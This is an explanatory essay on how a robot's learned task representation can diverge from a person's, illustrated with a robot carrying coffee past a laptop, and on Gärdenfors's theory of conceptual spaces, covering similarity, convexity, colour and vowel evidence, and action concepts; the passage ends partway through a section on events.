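# Conceptual Spaces as a Model of Human Task Representations, and Whether a Robot's Learned Representation Can Be Aligned to Them

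## What a robot represents about a task, and why it can differ from what a person has in mind

A conceptual space is a geometric model of how people represent objects, events and concepts. Points in the space represent objects or events, the distance between two points represents how different they are, and a concept such as "red" or "heavy" occupies a region. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed the theory, and researchers have applied it mostly to perception. A robot that learns a task from data also forms an internal representation, a set of quantities on which its behaviour depends. These may not be the quantities its user has in mind, a mismatch that roboticists call representation misalignment. One proposal is to measure the person's conceptual space for the task and compare the robot's representation with it.

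Much of the research on this problem uses a version of the same example, in which a robot carries a full mug of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. The person watching cares about how far the mug tilts, how close it comes to the laptop and how fast it moves. The robot's behaviour may depend on those three things, or on something else that happened to correlate with them in its training data.

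### From sensor readings to behaviour

A robot's observations are the data from its sensors, such as joint angles, camera images with depth, and estimated positions of objects. A person observes the same scene through eyes and ears, so the two start from different data. Raw observations can also contain many numbers. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulated a robot arm at a table with a laptop and a person nearby, and represented a single movement of 21 steps with 2,037 numbers. The simulated user's preferences depended on four quantities: the gripper's height above the table, whether it stayed upright, its distance from the laptop, and its distance from the person.

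Each of those four is a feature, a function that turns observations into one number describing one aspect of the task. Engineers can write features by hand. To produce an embedding, a neural network instead learns to turn each observation into a short list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space. Nobody specifies which aspects to describe, and no single number has to correspond to anything a person could name.

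The robot uses this information in a policy or a reward function. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. A reward function scores each situation, with higher scores for situations that suit the person better. For the mug, a policy outputs arm movements, while a reward function might subtract two points for the tilt and five for being so close to the laptop. With a reward function, the robot still has to search for movements that score well.

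Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) review more than a hundred robotics papers in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. They write the human's representation as a function φ_H and the robot's as a function φ_R. φ_H takes the person's observations so far, o_H, and keeps what matters for the task. For one moment of the carry, φ_H(o_H) might be (4 degrees, 35 centimetres, 0.2 metres per second). φ_R does the same with the robot's observations, o_R, and its output can be anything from the unprocessed camera images to a hand-written list of features or an embedding. Nobody can observe φ_H directly. It is a modelling assumption based on findings in psychology and neuroscience that people ignore much of what they perceive and build a task-specific representation from the rest.

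### Learning from people

In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, say by steering the arm past the laptop many times, and the robot fits a policy that reproduces the person's actions. In reward learning, the robot treats demonstrations, corrections or comparisons as evidence of what the person wants, estimates a reward function from them, and then looks for a policy that scores well on it. Imitation requires no theory of the person, but it copies the person's mistakes and works badly in unfamiliar situations. Reward learning tends to work better there, but it requires a lot of data and an assumption about how people's choices reflect their wishes.

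For comparisons, the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. A person who sees two movements, A and B, picks A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))),

where R is the reward. If the rewards are equal, the person picks A half the time; if A's reward is higher by one, 73% of the time. The robot adjusts R until the choices it has collected come out as probable as possible.

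Both methods assume that φ_H is recoverable from φ_R. The person who slowed the arm down did so because the laptop was near, which is part of φ_H, but the robot can attribute the slowing only to something in φ_R. Similarly, in reward learning, the person judges the movement as represented in φ_H, and the robot interprets that judgment as if it were about φ_R. In their review, Bobu and colleagues write that "it is unreasonable to assume that robot and human representations will naturally align". Designers cannot list in advance everything a user might care about, and few users will give enough demonstrations for a network to learn it without other help.

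### Two ways to get the mug wrong

Suppose φ_R contains tilt and speed but not the distance from the laptop. Two carries with the same tilt and speed then map to the same point, even if one passes half a metre from the laptop and the other passes directly over the keyboard. Any function of φ_R must therefore give both the same score, no matter how many demonstrations the robot learns from. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) makes the general point that the choice of features limits which reward functions a robot can learn, whether it combines the features in a weighted sum or in a neural network.

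A missing aspect can also be hard to notice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this robot gives the person an equal chance of choosing either carry. Ten safe choices in a row would then have a probability of about one in a thousand, so seeing them is a possible sign that something is missing. Real answers are less consistent, and Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, point out that a robot then has trouble telling a gap in its representation from ordinary human error. They add that the aspect may be present but badly learned, because the robot saw too few examples of it. In that case the robot needs more data on the feature it has, and teaching it a new one would be wasted effort.

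The other failure is that the network learns an irrelevant aspect because of a spurious correlation. Suppose that in every demonstration the laptop sat on a blue desk mat. Avoiding the mat and avoiding the laptop then produce the same movements, so the network may come to depend on whichever is easier to extract from the image, and a big blue patch is easy to extract. A robot that relies on the mat will perform well when the mat is there but may fail to avoid a laptop on bare wood.

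Roboticists call this shortcut learning, and *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives the condition that a shortcut breaks. Write u for the feature that ought to determine the action (where the laptop is), v for the shortcut (where the mat is) and a for the action. A sound policy satisfies

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u),

which means that once the laptop's position is fixed, moving the mat changes nothing. Training can violate the condition even when u predicts the right action better than v does, so long as v is easier to learn. Reward functions are open to the same fault. For the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", as *Masked IRL* (2025) sets out, only the positions of the gripper and the laptop matter, yet a reward model can exploit any other part of the state that correlates with them.

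This happens on physical robots too. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. The training set contained both motions equally often, but each appeared mostly with one background colour. The researchers tested the robot against a white background, which had mostly appeared with the horizontal pull, and traced its failures to the demonstrations that paired the two. Rebalancing the data brought the success rate to 84%. A competing diagnostic method, which trained classifiers to tell failed states from successful ones, seems to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, the cue that was supposed to decide the motion. Examining a robot's failures can therefore still lead researchers to the wrong cause.

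Larger models have not solved the problem. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists incidental factors that robot policies may rely on, including camera viewpoint, background and lighting. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) cites evidence that the instruction has little influence when the scene's appearance already determines the behaviour, and argues that more data helps only if it adds the relevant variation. If the laptop has always been on the same blue mat, another thousand carries past it there would add very little, but a few with the mat somewhere else might help a lot.

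### Human geometry as a target

With a description of φ_H, a designer could check φ_R for both faults before the robot spilled any coffee. The theory of conceptual spaces suggests a form for that description. If people organise concepts along quality dimensions (respects in which things can be alike or different, such as weight or brightness) and each concept fills a convex region (one without dents or holes), then φ_H for the mug is a space whose axes include tilt, laptop distance and speed, and "carrying it carefully" is a convex region in that space. Researchers could estimate distances in the space by asking people how similar they find different ways of carrying the mug.

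This would allow fairly concrete tests of the robot's representation, φ_R. Carries that people find nearly identical should lie close together in it, and carries that differ in their distance from the laptop should lie apart. Shifting the mat should not change a carry's position. If the robot's space fails one of these tests, further training could push it towards the human one. This approach assumes that a concept like careful carrying has the kind of geometry that colours have, that different people's spaces agree well enough to serve as a target, and that the robot and the person represent the task along the same dimensions.

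The idea grew out of a puzzle about induction. In *Induction, Conceptual Spaces and Ai* (1990), Gärdenfors asked which properties can support a step from observed cases to new ones. Philosophers had run into trouble trying to answer this in terms of a fixed language and its logic, and Gärdenfors argued that AI systems with knowledge in linguistic form would too. Gärdenfors proposed representing knowledge along quality dimensions, which make it possible to define the "natural" properties that carry over to new cases. The blue mat poses much the same puzzle, since "keep away from laptops" and "keep away from blue mats" fit the demonstrations equally well. The full theory appeared in the book *Conceptual Spaces: The Geometry of Thought* (2000), which Foo (2001) reviewed under the same title for *AI Magazine*.

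Kaj Sotala brought the question to AI safety in a 2015 workshop paper, *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*. Sotala was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper argues that the human brain seems to form concepts by a fairly limited set of rules and mechanisms, so an AI built on similar ones might arrive at similar concepts. This matters for notions such as well-being or rights, which nobody can formally define. In the comments on the announcement post, *My new paper*, Sotala explained that one can specify a concept without defining it, by building a system able to learn it. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* notice lists the main obstacles: human thought depends on having a body, it retains vestiges of evolution, concepts are partly social, and researchers need a way to compare a human's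 concepts with a machine's. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, records a recommended grant of $20,000 for a follow-up project with a particular focus on deep learning. In the 2022 paper and the 2024 review, Bobu and Peng came to the comparison problem through a practical one, robots that had learned the wrong thing from their users.

### Whether anyone has tried it

No published study appears to have both measured people's conceptual space for a task and then used that space as the target for a robot's learned policy. Searches of the preprint literature up to late 2026 found only studies that do part of this, though the searches could have missed work published elsewhere.

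SIRL comes closest. After the simulations, Bobu and colleagues showed ten people sets of three movements by a simulated arm over a table with a laptop on it. For each of 100 sets, each person chose the two movements that were most alike. Training then pulled those two together in the robot's embedding and pushed the third away. The trained embedding predicted the two features of interest, height above the table and distance from the laptop, twice as well as an untrained network. Reward functions built on it also matched people's preferences better on average, even for a person whose similarity answers were left out of training.

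This result is real, though smaller than in simulation, where the simulated user never gave a careless answer. But the experimenters had described the two features to the participants beforehand, and they concede that they "almost 'engineered' their internal representation". We therefore cannot tell from the answers what space people would have used on their own. The study also stops at reward functions and leaves policies to future work.

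Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, did adjust the policy of a physical robot. For each of three tasks, they collected 20 preference rankings of robot videos and used them to retrain the vision encoder, which turns images into an embedding. They then generated 200 artificial rankings from the retrained encoder and used those to adjust the policy. In one task, the user wanted the robot to lift a cup by the handle without touching the inside. It did so in a fifth of the trials before the adjustment and in four fifths afterwards. The score rose from 0.2 to 0.5 for placing a fork in a bowl, and from 0.4 to 0.7 for picking up a bag of chips without crushing it. Each score is based on only 15 trials, but the gains are large.

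Tian and colleagues, however, measured preference. Their method treats two videos as similar when the user likes them about equally. A user may dislike a video in which the robot spills the coffee as much as one in which it scrapes the laptop. A ranking then gives the robot little reason to place the two videos apart, even though they would lie far from each other in a conceptual space.

Other projects explicitly use Gärdenfors's theory, but for a different purpose. The household robot in *A Personalized Household Assistive Robot that Learns and Creates New Breakfast Options* (2023) stores each breakfast (cereal, milk, bowl and spoon, for instance) as a point whose dimensions record which objects are present. In *Inherently Interpretable Knowledge Representation for a Trustworthy Artificially Intelligent Agent*, Galetić and Nottle of Airbus use regions over readable dimensions to classify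 things for machines that work alongside factory workers. Both projects build the space into the machine to organise what it perceives, rather than using a space measured from people to correct a policy.

Limits in the theory may partly explain the gap. *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026), a study of chess strategies, notes that conceptual spaces have done well in perceptual domains but that their use for temporal or goal-oriented concepts "remains limited". Finding the right dimensions is hard when they are not physical or perceptual. For example, nobody has yet worked out the dimensions of carrying the mug carefully, whereas the dimensions of its colour are well studied.

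## How a conceptual space represents objects, properties and concepts

Colour is the usual first example of a conceptual space. *From Sensations to Concepts* (Gärdenfors, 2018) describes it with three dimensions. Brightness runs along a vertical axis from black through grey to white. Saturation is the intensity of a colour, from greyish to vivid. Hue forms a circle that runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Every shade is one point in this space, and the point for orange lies closer to yellow than to blue.

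### Dimensions and domains

Each quality dimension has its own shape. Weight starts at zero and has no upper limit, so it is a half-line. Pitch runs from low to high, but a tone also resembles the tone an octave above it, because the two share many harmonics (higher frequencies that sound along with the basic one). Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, also allows dimensions that only sort things into classes, such as species in an evolutionary tree. The distance between two species is the length of the path between them in the tree, so a whale is closer to a rat than to a fish.

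People learn some dimensions late. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and they learn to distinguish the two only at about age five. Newton separated mass from weight, although people can hardly perceive the difference. Some dimensions, such as time, also differ between cultures.

Psychologists call dimensions integral if an object cannot be given a value on one without also being given a value on the others. An object with a hue must also have a brightness and a saturation, and a sound with a pitch must also have a loudness. Size and hue are separable, since a person can specify one without specifying the other. Gärdenfors defines a domain as a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all other dimensions. Colour, taste and shape are examples of domains.

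A property, such as red or sweet, is a region within one domain. A concept, such as "apple", combines regions from several domains. *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2017) gives the example of an apple, which combines the red region of the colour domain with the round region of the shape domain, and a banana, which combines yellow with cylindrical. To classify a new fruit, a program works out its position in each domain and checks which concept's regions contain it. *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (Hernández-Conde) summarises the full definition of a concept before criticising it. That definition also includes a weight for how much each domain matters to the concept, and information about how the concept's regions correlate. In fruit, for instance, colour and ripeness vary together.

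### Experienced and measured dimensions

A person's experience of a quality can be structured quite differently from an instrument's reading of it. Jäger (2010) points out in *The semantics of color terms* that a full physical description of light needs infinitely many dimensions, because light has a separate intensity at every wavelength. Colour as people experience it needs only three. In sound, if an engineer removes the lowest frequency from a complex tone, listeners still hear the pitch of the missing frequency.

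Gärdenfors distinguishes phenomenal dimensions, which describe experience, from scientific dimensions, which belong to a scientific theory. To explain how people think, researchers need the phenomenal dimensions, and they have to find the geometry of these dimensions through psychological measurement because it does not follow from physics. Engineers mostly describe a robot in scientific dimensions. Gärdenfors mentions brightness, radar echo delay and gripper pressure as possible inputs, and wheel motor voltages as outputs.

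The distinction matters even when the human dimension and the robot's have the same name. A sensor in the robot's wrist might record the mug's tilt in degrees, with equal steps. To the person watching, the step from 2 to 4 degrees may not matter, while the step from 20 to 22, with the coffee at the rim, is alarming. The two scales would then put tilts in the same order but different distances apart, and distances in a conceptual space depend on how different things are.

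### Distance and similarity

Within a domain, distance is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, with a weight for each dimension:

d(x, y) = √( w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + … )

Here x₁ and y₁ are the positions of two objects on the first dimension. The dimension weight w₁ sets how much a difference on that dimension counts in the present context. Across domains, the separate distances add up:

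D(x, y) = d_colour(x, y) + d_shape(x, y) + …

Mathematicians call a sum of this kind a city-block distance, because a pedestrian in a grid of streets has to walk along the sides of each block. The terms of the sum can have weights too. If two mugs differ by 0.3 in brightness, 0.4 in saturation and 0.2 in size, and every weight is one, their distance in colour is 0.5 and their total distance is 0.7.

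In *The Problem of Combining Integral and Separable Dimensions*, Johannesson tested whether people combine differences in this way. In the first experiment, twelve participants rated how much the two parallelograms in each pair differed. The parallelograms varied in saturation and brightness, which earlier studies had found to be integral, and in height and tilt, which they had found to be separable. Across the experiments, adding a distance for shape to a distance for colour described the ratings better than any single formula for all four dimensions, except when the figures were so alike that participants confused them.

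Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

s(x, y) = exp(−c · D(x, y))

The constant c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed this rule, and *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World* (Scholz, 2025) notes that Gärdenfors adopted it directly. With c = 5, identical objects have a similarity of 1, objects at a distance of 0.2 have 0.37, and objects at 0.4 have 0.14. The same increase in distance therefore lowers similarity a lot when objects are close together and very little when they are already far apart.

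Suppose the mug's tilt and speed are each measured from 0 to 1. A typical careful carry has a tilt of 0.05 and a speed of 0.2, and a typical careless one has a tilt of 0.45 and a speed of 0.8. The robot now carries the mug almost level but rather fast, with a tilt of 0.10 and a speed of 0.6. Whether this counts as careful depends on the weights given to tilt and speed.

| Distance rule | Distance to careful carry | Distance to careless carry | Result |
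|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, equal weights | 0.403 | 0.403 | tie |
| Euclidean, squared tilt differences count double | 0.406 | 0.534 | careful |
| Euclidean, squared speed differences count double | 0.568 | 0.450 | careless |
| City-block, equal weights | 0.450 | 0.550 | careful |

If tilt and speed have equal weight, the new carry is equally far from careful and careless. Someone worried about spills would probably give tilt more weight and call the carry careful, while someone worried about a collision would give speed more weight and call it careless. A robot can therefore use the same two dimensions as its user and measure both perfectly, but still classify the carry differently because it weights them differently.

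The choice of distance formula also matters. Tilt and speed look separable because a person can easily judge one and ignore the other. If they are, city-block distance applies, and the carry counts as careful even with equal weights. But whether they are separable is a guess about how people perceive carrying, and only an experiment could confirm it.

### Judgments that do not behave like distances

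A distance has to be the same in both directions. In the 1970s the psychologist Amos Tversky found that similarity judgments often depend on the direction of comparison. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so going from A to C directly is never longer than going by way of B. Under the exponential rule, the similarity of A and C must then be at least the similarity of A and B multiplied by that of B and C. Tversky's counterexample was that Jamaica resembles Cuba and Cuba resembles the Soviet Union, but Jamaica hardly resembles the Soviet Union. If the two close pairs each had a similarity of 0.8, the similarity of Jamaica and the Soviet Union would have to be at least 0.64.

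Dimension weights can resolve both problems. People comparing Jamaica with Cuba think about geography, and people comparing Cuba with the Soviet Union think about politics. Since each comparison uses its own weights, the three distances don't have to form a triangle. Asking how much North Korea is like China may draw attention to China's best-known characteristics, so the weights change when the question is reversed. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If researchers can choose new weights for every comparison after seeing the answers, they can fit almost any result, so the weights have to come from an independent source, such as the stated purpose of the task.

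The explanation is less convincing for simple shapes, where the topic does not change from one pair to the next. Tversky and Itamar Gati had people compare parallelograms of different heights and tilts. City-block distance (r = 1) and Euclidean distance (r = 2) are both cases of a general formula that raises the difference on each dimension to a power r, adds the results and takes the r-th root. Johannesson reports that city-block distance fitted the parallelogram judgments better than Euclidean distance, and that the best value of r was sometimes slightly below 1. The triangle inequality fails when r is below 1. With r = 0.5, for example, two figures that differ by 1 in both height and tilt are 4 apart, although a figure with the height of one and the tilt of the other is at a distance of 1 from each.

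These findings most undermine precise predictions of similarity. Gärdenfors does not require every conceptual space to have exact distances, and the central hypothesis about concepts depends on the weaker notion of one thing lying between two others.

### Convex regions and prototypes

Gärdenfors hypothesizes that "a natural concept is a convex region of a conceptual space." On this view, if two objects are examples of a concept, everything between them must be an example too. In a Euclidean space, a region is convex if, for any points x and y in it, it also contains every point λx + (1 − λ)y, with λ from 0 to 1. Gärdenfors conjectures that most simple words in natural languages express concepts of this kind.

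The criterion excludes the artificial predicates that philosophers have used to challenge induction. The best known is Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits both "grue" and "green" equally well, but "grue" does not correspond to a convex region of the ordinary space.

However, convexity would not exclude a rule based on the blue desk mat in the robot's training data. "Keep away from blue mats" is just as convex as "keep away from laptops", because blue is a convex region of colour and "far away" is a convex region of distance. Rejecting the rule requires knowing that the mat's colour is not a dimension of the task. Gärdenfors describes convexity as a "necessary but perhaps not sufficient condition" on natural concepts.

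Prototypes are part of the case for convexity. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category more typical than others. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. A region of a space can represent these differences because some of its points are more central than others. The most central point is the prototype, which need not be an actual object and can leave some values unspecified. The prototypical bird, for example, has a shape but presumably no particular age.

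Prototypes can also generate the regions. Suppose a person remembers only one prototype for each category and assigns every new object to the nearest. This rule divides the space into cells, one around each prototype, in a pattern called a Voronoi tessellation. With Euclidean distance, the cells are always convex, and the mug example shows why. Write t for tilt and s for speed. A carry lies on the border between careful and careless if its squared distances to the two prototypes are equal:

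(t − 0.05)² + (s − 0.2)² = (t − 0.45)² + (s − 0.8)²

Multiplying out the brackets gives t² and s² on both sides, and these cancel to leave 2t + 3s = 2. This is a straight line with all the careful carries on one side, and each side of a straight line is convex. With more prototypes, each cell is the overlap of several such half-planes, and an overlap of convex sets is convex. Changing the dimension weights changes the line's angle, but the line stays straight.

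A person who categorises like this needs to remember only two points and two weights to classify every possible carry of the mug, and a few examples may be enough to find the points.

### Evidence from colours and vowels

The most extensive evidence for convexity comes from how languages name colours. For a study published in 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay interviewed speakers of 20 languages, most of them from unrelated parts of the world, around San Francisco Bay. Using a chart of colour chips, they asked which basic colour terms each language had, which chips each term covered, and which chips were its best examples. The languages divided up the colours differently but followed common tendencies, and Gärdenfors thinks the results strongly support the claim that colour terms cover convex regions.

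Other researchers criticised the study's methods, and in 1976 Kay and colleagues began a much larger study, the World Color Survey. The survey collected colour names from an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages, according to Kay and Cook in *World Color Survey*. The researchers showed each person 330 colour chips, one at a time in random order, and asked for the name of each colour. In *Natural color categories are convex sets*, Jäger (2009) used these data to test Gärdenfors's hypothesis.

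Individual answers were very noisy, so Jäger first smoothed them with principal component analysis, which keeps the main patterns of variation and discards the rest. Fifteen patterns accounted for 91.6% of the variation. Jäger then placed the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distances approximate perceived differences. For each pair of colour categories in a naming system, a program looked for the flat boundary that best separated them. Regions with only flat boundaries are always convex, so the share of chips that fall in the right region measures how close the categories are to being convex. This share averaged 93.7% in the results Jäger presented in 2010.

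This strongly supports convexity, although the smoothing removed irregularities, some of which may have been real features of how a speaker used a word. The smoothing could not have built in convexity directly, because it used only the names and not the chips' positions in colour space. In *Colors, features and power laws*, Jäger concludes that colour terms form convex regions "with a good approximation". The same data gave less support to Berlin and Kay's stronger claim that colour-naming systems divide into possible and impossible ones. Jäger found a gradual transition from probable to improbable systems.

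Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, argue that convexity does not explain why languages have the colour terms they have, even if nearly all of those terms are convex. They measured a category's convexity by dividing its size by the size of the smallest convex region that contains it. The 110 systems scored high. They then shifted each system around the hue circle, so that its terms covered the wrong colours, and the shifted systems scored high too. They also generated 971,525 perfectly convex systems, many of which looked highly unnatural and would have been poor tools for communication. A measure of efficiency, which balances how much information words convey against how complex the vocabulary is, separated real systems from shifted ones better than convexity did, and convexity added almost nothing to the separation once they had taken efficiency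 into account.

These results fit the view that convexity is a necessary condition but excludes too little. But Imel and Zaslavsky also prove that the most efficient vocabulary is sometimes not convex. In their example, a friend needs to know whether to go straight (forwards or backwards) or turn (left or right). On a circle of directions, "left" lies between "forwards" and "backwards", so "straight" is not convex, although it could be the most useful word here.

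Tasks seem likely to produce concepts of this kind. The robot can safely carry the mug past the laptop on the left or right, but not over the middle. The safe region therefore has a gap along the dimension of the mug's sideways position, so it isn't convex. If the dimension is instead the mug's distance from the laptop, the safe region is every distance beyond some minimum, which is convex. Whether a concept is convex can thus depend on which dimensions the researcher chose.

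Vowels are the other standard example. A vowel sound has a basic frequency and several simultaneous higher frequencies, called formants, and the first two formants are generally enough to identify it. In a study published in 1961, Grant Fairbanks and Patricia Grubb recorded which vowel sounds speakers of General American English approved as good examples of their own vowels, which ones at least three quarters of listeners identified correctly, and which of those were the most representative. Gärdenfors plots the results with the logarithms of the two formant frequencies as axes, and each vowel occupies a convex region, with the preferred examples inside it. There is much less evidence than for colour, since it comes from a diagram for one language, but Gärdenfors conjectures that vowels form convex regions in every language.

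The dimensions of a concept can be real and measurable even if nobody who uses the concept knows what they are. People used vowels, for example, long before phoneticians discovered formants. The concept of carrying something carefully may also have real, measurable dimensions that its users don't know.

### The case against convexity

Hernández-Conde argues that neither the evidence nor the theory's own principles justify requiring convexity. The perceptual evidence may not extend to other kinds of concept, and prototype effects do not require convexity either. If an object belongs to a category because it is close to the prototype, anything on the straight line between them should also belong. This makes the region star-shaped, meaning that a straight line from its centre to any other point in the region stays inside it. Convexity is a much stronger condition because every point in the region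 must have this property. A five-pointed star is not convex, since only points around its middle have it.

Jäger (2007) showed in *The evolution of convex categories* that convex categories can emerge as communication strategies evolve, without anyone stipulating them. However, the model assumes Euclidean distance, and Hernández-Conde objects that this already guarantees convex cells, so citing the result as separate evidence for them is circular.

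The nearest-prototype rule produces convex cells only under certain conditions. One study of integral dimensions found that an exponent of r = 1.7 fitted best. This is close to the Euclidean value of 2, but Hernández-Conde shows that cells with r = 1.7 can have dents. Weighting the prototypes can also produce dents. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs and only a few foxes might call an unfamiliar fox a dog, as if distances to "fox" counted for more. Hernández-Conde suggests multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples the person has seen. The squares in the border equation then no longer cancel, and the border becomes an arc. In a space with four prototypes, raising the weight of the central one from 1 to 1.15 dents the neighbouring cells.

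City-block distance, which the theory prescribes for separable dimensions, causes the most trouble in the mug example. With the same two prototypes as before, a carry with a tilt of 0.2 and a speed of 0.5 is 0.45 from careful and 0.55 from careless, so it counts as careful. A carry with a tilt of 0.8 and a speed of 0.25 is 0.80 from careful and 0.90 from careless, so it also counts as careful. The carry exactly halfway between them has a tilt of 0.5 and a speed of 0.375. It is 0.625 from careful and 0.475 from careless, so it counts as careless even though it lies between two careful carries.

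Gärdenfors replied in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* that he meant convexity as a hypothesis that could turn out false, not as a necessary truth. He argues that this testability gives the theory most of its empirical content, and that Hernández-Conde has shown only that convexity could fail, not that it does. He agrees that prototypes alone imply only star-shaped regions, and proposes convexity as a bolder prediction. He adds that the theory does not depend on the nearest-prototype rule. "Heavy" has no prototype, for example, but everything above a certain weight still forms a convex region. Where the rule and convexity conflict, as they can with city-block distance, experiments have to decide which describes people's concepts. Gärdenfors knows of no psychological data that support weighting prototypes by number of examples.

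The two also disagree about particular concepts. Hernández-Conde points out that the outline of an apple has a dent at the stalk. Gärdenfors answers that convexity concerns the space of shapes, not the shapes themselves. It means that any shape between two apple shapes should also be an apple shape. Another example is the swan, which is black or white and never, as far as anyone knows, a shade in between. Gärdenfors answers that colour does not define swans. If explorers found a yellow bird that was otherwise like a swan, they would call it a swan, much as Europeans did when they first saw black ones in Australia.

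Both answers seem right, but for the one about apples, Gärdenfors grants that nobody can test the prediction about shapes directly until someone has specified the structure of the shape domain. The same applies to any concept whose dimensions are unknown. If a researcher found a dent in the region for careful carrying, the concept might not be convex, or the researcher might have used sideways position where people use distance. Convexity is a real test only if the dimensions are fixed beforehand, on other evidence.

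### Correlated dimensions and star-shaped regions

City-block distance creates a further problem even without prototypes, because it changes what "between" means. A point lies between two others if passing through it doesn't lengthen the trip from one to the other. In a grid of streets, many routes between two corners are equally short, so every point in the rectangle spanned by the two corners lies between them. A region that is convex in this sense must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

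Boxes cannot express how one dimension depends on another. Suppose a careful carrier moves slowly near the laptop but may move fast far from it. On scales from 0 to 1, a carry with distance 0.1 and speed 0.1 is careful, and so is one with distance 0.9 and speed 0.9. A carry with distance 0.1 and speed 0.9 is not careful, because it passes close to the laptop at high speed. Its city-block distance from each of the careful carries is 0.8, and they are 1.6 apart, so it lies between them under that metric. A concept of careful carrying that is convex in this sense would have to include it.

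*Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2018) replaces convex regions with fuzzy star-shaped ones. In a fuzzy region, an object can belong to a concept to a degree. A star-shaped region only has to include every point between each member and the centre. If the centre of careful carrying is at distance 0.5 and speed 0.5, the region can stretch down to the slow, close carry and up to the fast, distant one without including the rush past the keyboard, which does not lie between the centre and either of them.

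Star-shaped regions fit more concepts than convex regions do, but they support fewer inferences. If the region for careful carrying is convex, a robot that has seen its user approve two different carries can assume that any mixture of the two is acceptable. If the region is only star-shaped, the robot can safely move from an approved carry towards the prototype, but the user might reject a mixture of two approved carries.

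## How the theory extends to actions, goals and tasks

"Red" and "round" describe an object at a single moment. Carrying a mug takes several seconds, changes the mug's location and serves a purpose, so a description of the task must also cover movement, effects and goals. In *Representing actions and functional properties in conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors notes that people sort many everyday things, such as chairs, clocks and telephones, by what they are for. He and several colleagues have since extended the theory to actions and events. Psychologists have separately studied which parts of a situation people represent when they plan.

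### Actions as patterns of forces

Gärdenfors, in *How can robots generalize actions?*, proposes that people recognise an action by the pattern of forces that generates it, and that an action concept such as walking is a convex region in a space of these patterns. A pattern may be a single upward force, as in lifting a mug, or many forces acting together, as in walking or swimming. Walking lies closer to running than to throwing in this space. Warglien, Gärdenfors and Westera (2012), in *Event structure, conceptual spaces and the semantics of verbs*, treat marching and strutting as smaller regions inside walking, which explains why anyone who is marching must also be walking.

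People cannot see forces directly, so they would have to infer them from movement. This is physically possible because force equals mass times acceleration, and acceleration follows from how positions change over time. The best-known evidence comes from a 1973 study by the psychologist Gunnar Johansson, described in *Events and Causal Mappings Modeled in Conceptual Spaces* (Gärdenfors, 2020). Johansson attached light bulbs to the joints of actors dressed in black and filmed them against a black background as they walked, ran and danced. Viewers saw only moving dots but categorised the actions correctly within a few hundred milliseconds.

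Movement alone is therefore enough to identify an action. But viewers could have done equally well by comparing patterns of motion without considering forces. Experiments by the psychologist Phillip Wolff tested reasoning about forces more directly. Adults could estimate how a boat would cross a lake when its motor and the wind pushed it in different directions. Their judgments about whether a force had caused, enabled or prevented the outcome depended on how the forces combined. These results suggest that people reason about forces, but not that their action concepts are convex. In *Using Conceptual Spaces to Model Actions and Events*, Gärdenfors and Warglien call their evidence for treating action categories as convex regions "indirect".

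In *Human locomotion in languages*, Malt, Ameel and colleagues (2013) tested how people group and name ways of moving on foot. A student trained in dance acted out gaits on an outdoor walkway, and the researchers selected 36 clips, from strolling to galloping. The participants were speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese. Seventy-nine people sorted the clips by physical similarity, and another 103 typed what the student was doing.

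The four language groups sorted the clips in much the same way, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.89. A two-dimensional map of the results mainly separated gaits in which the legs swing like pendulums, with one foot always on the ground, from gaits in which the body bounces off the ground. Names largely followed the clusters on this map, with 8 cases of a name appearing outside its usual cluster in English, 9 in Dutch, 11 in Japanese and 12 in Spanish. The languages differed more in how finely they divided the map, with the number of common names ranging from 5 in Spanish to 14 in English.

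This is roughly what one would expect if verbs named regions of a shared space, but Malt and colleagues did not measure forces or convexity. They also found that the walker's goals had little influence on the names, except that skipping and galloping may have been grouped together because both seem playful. Goals had little chance to matter, because the clips showed the same woman on the same walkway with no task to complete. *Manners of human gait*, a study of five languages, also examined longer descriptions of movement and identified the actor's attitude, effort and posture as separate kinds of information in them. "Carefully" seems closer to these than to the difference between walking and running.

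### Events, causes and results

The same force can affect a full mug and an empty one differently, so a description of a task must include both the force and what happens to the mug. Warglien and colleagues represent an event with at least one object and two vectors (arrows with a direction and a length). The force vector represents the cause, and the result vector represents the change in the object's properties. The object that changes is the patient, and whoever or whatever exerts the force is the agent.

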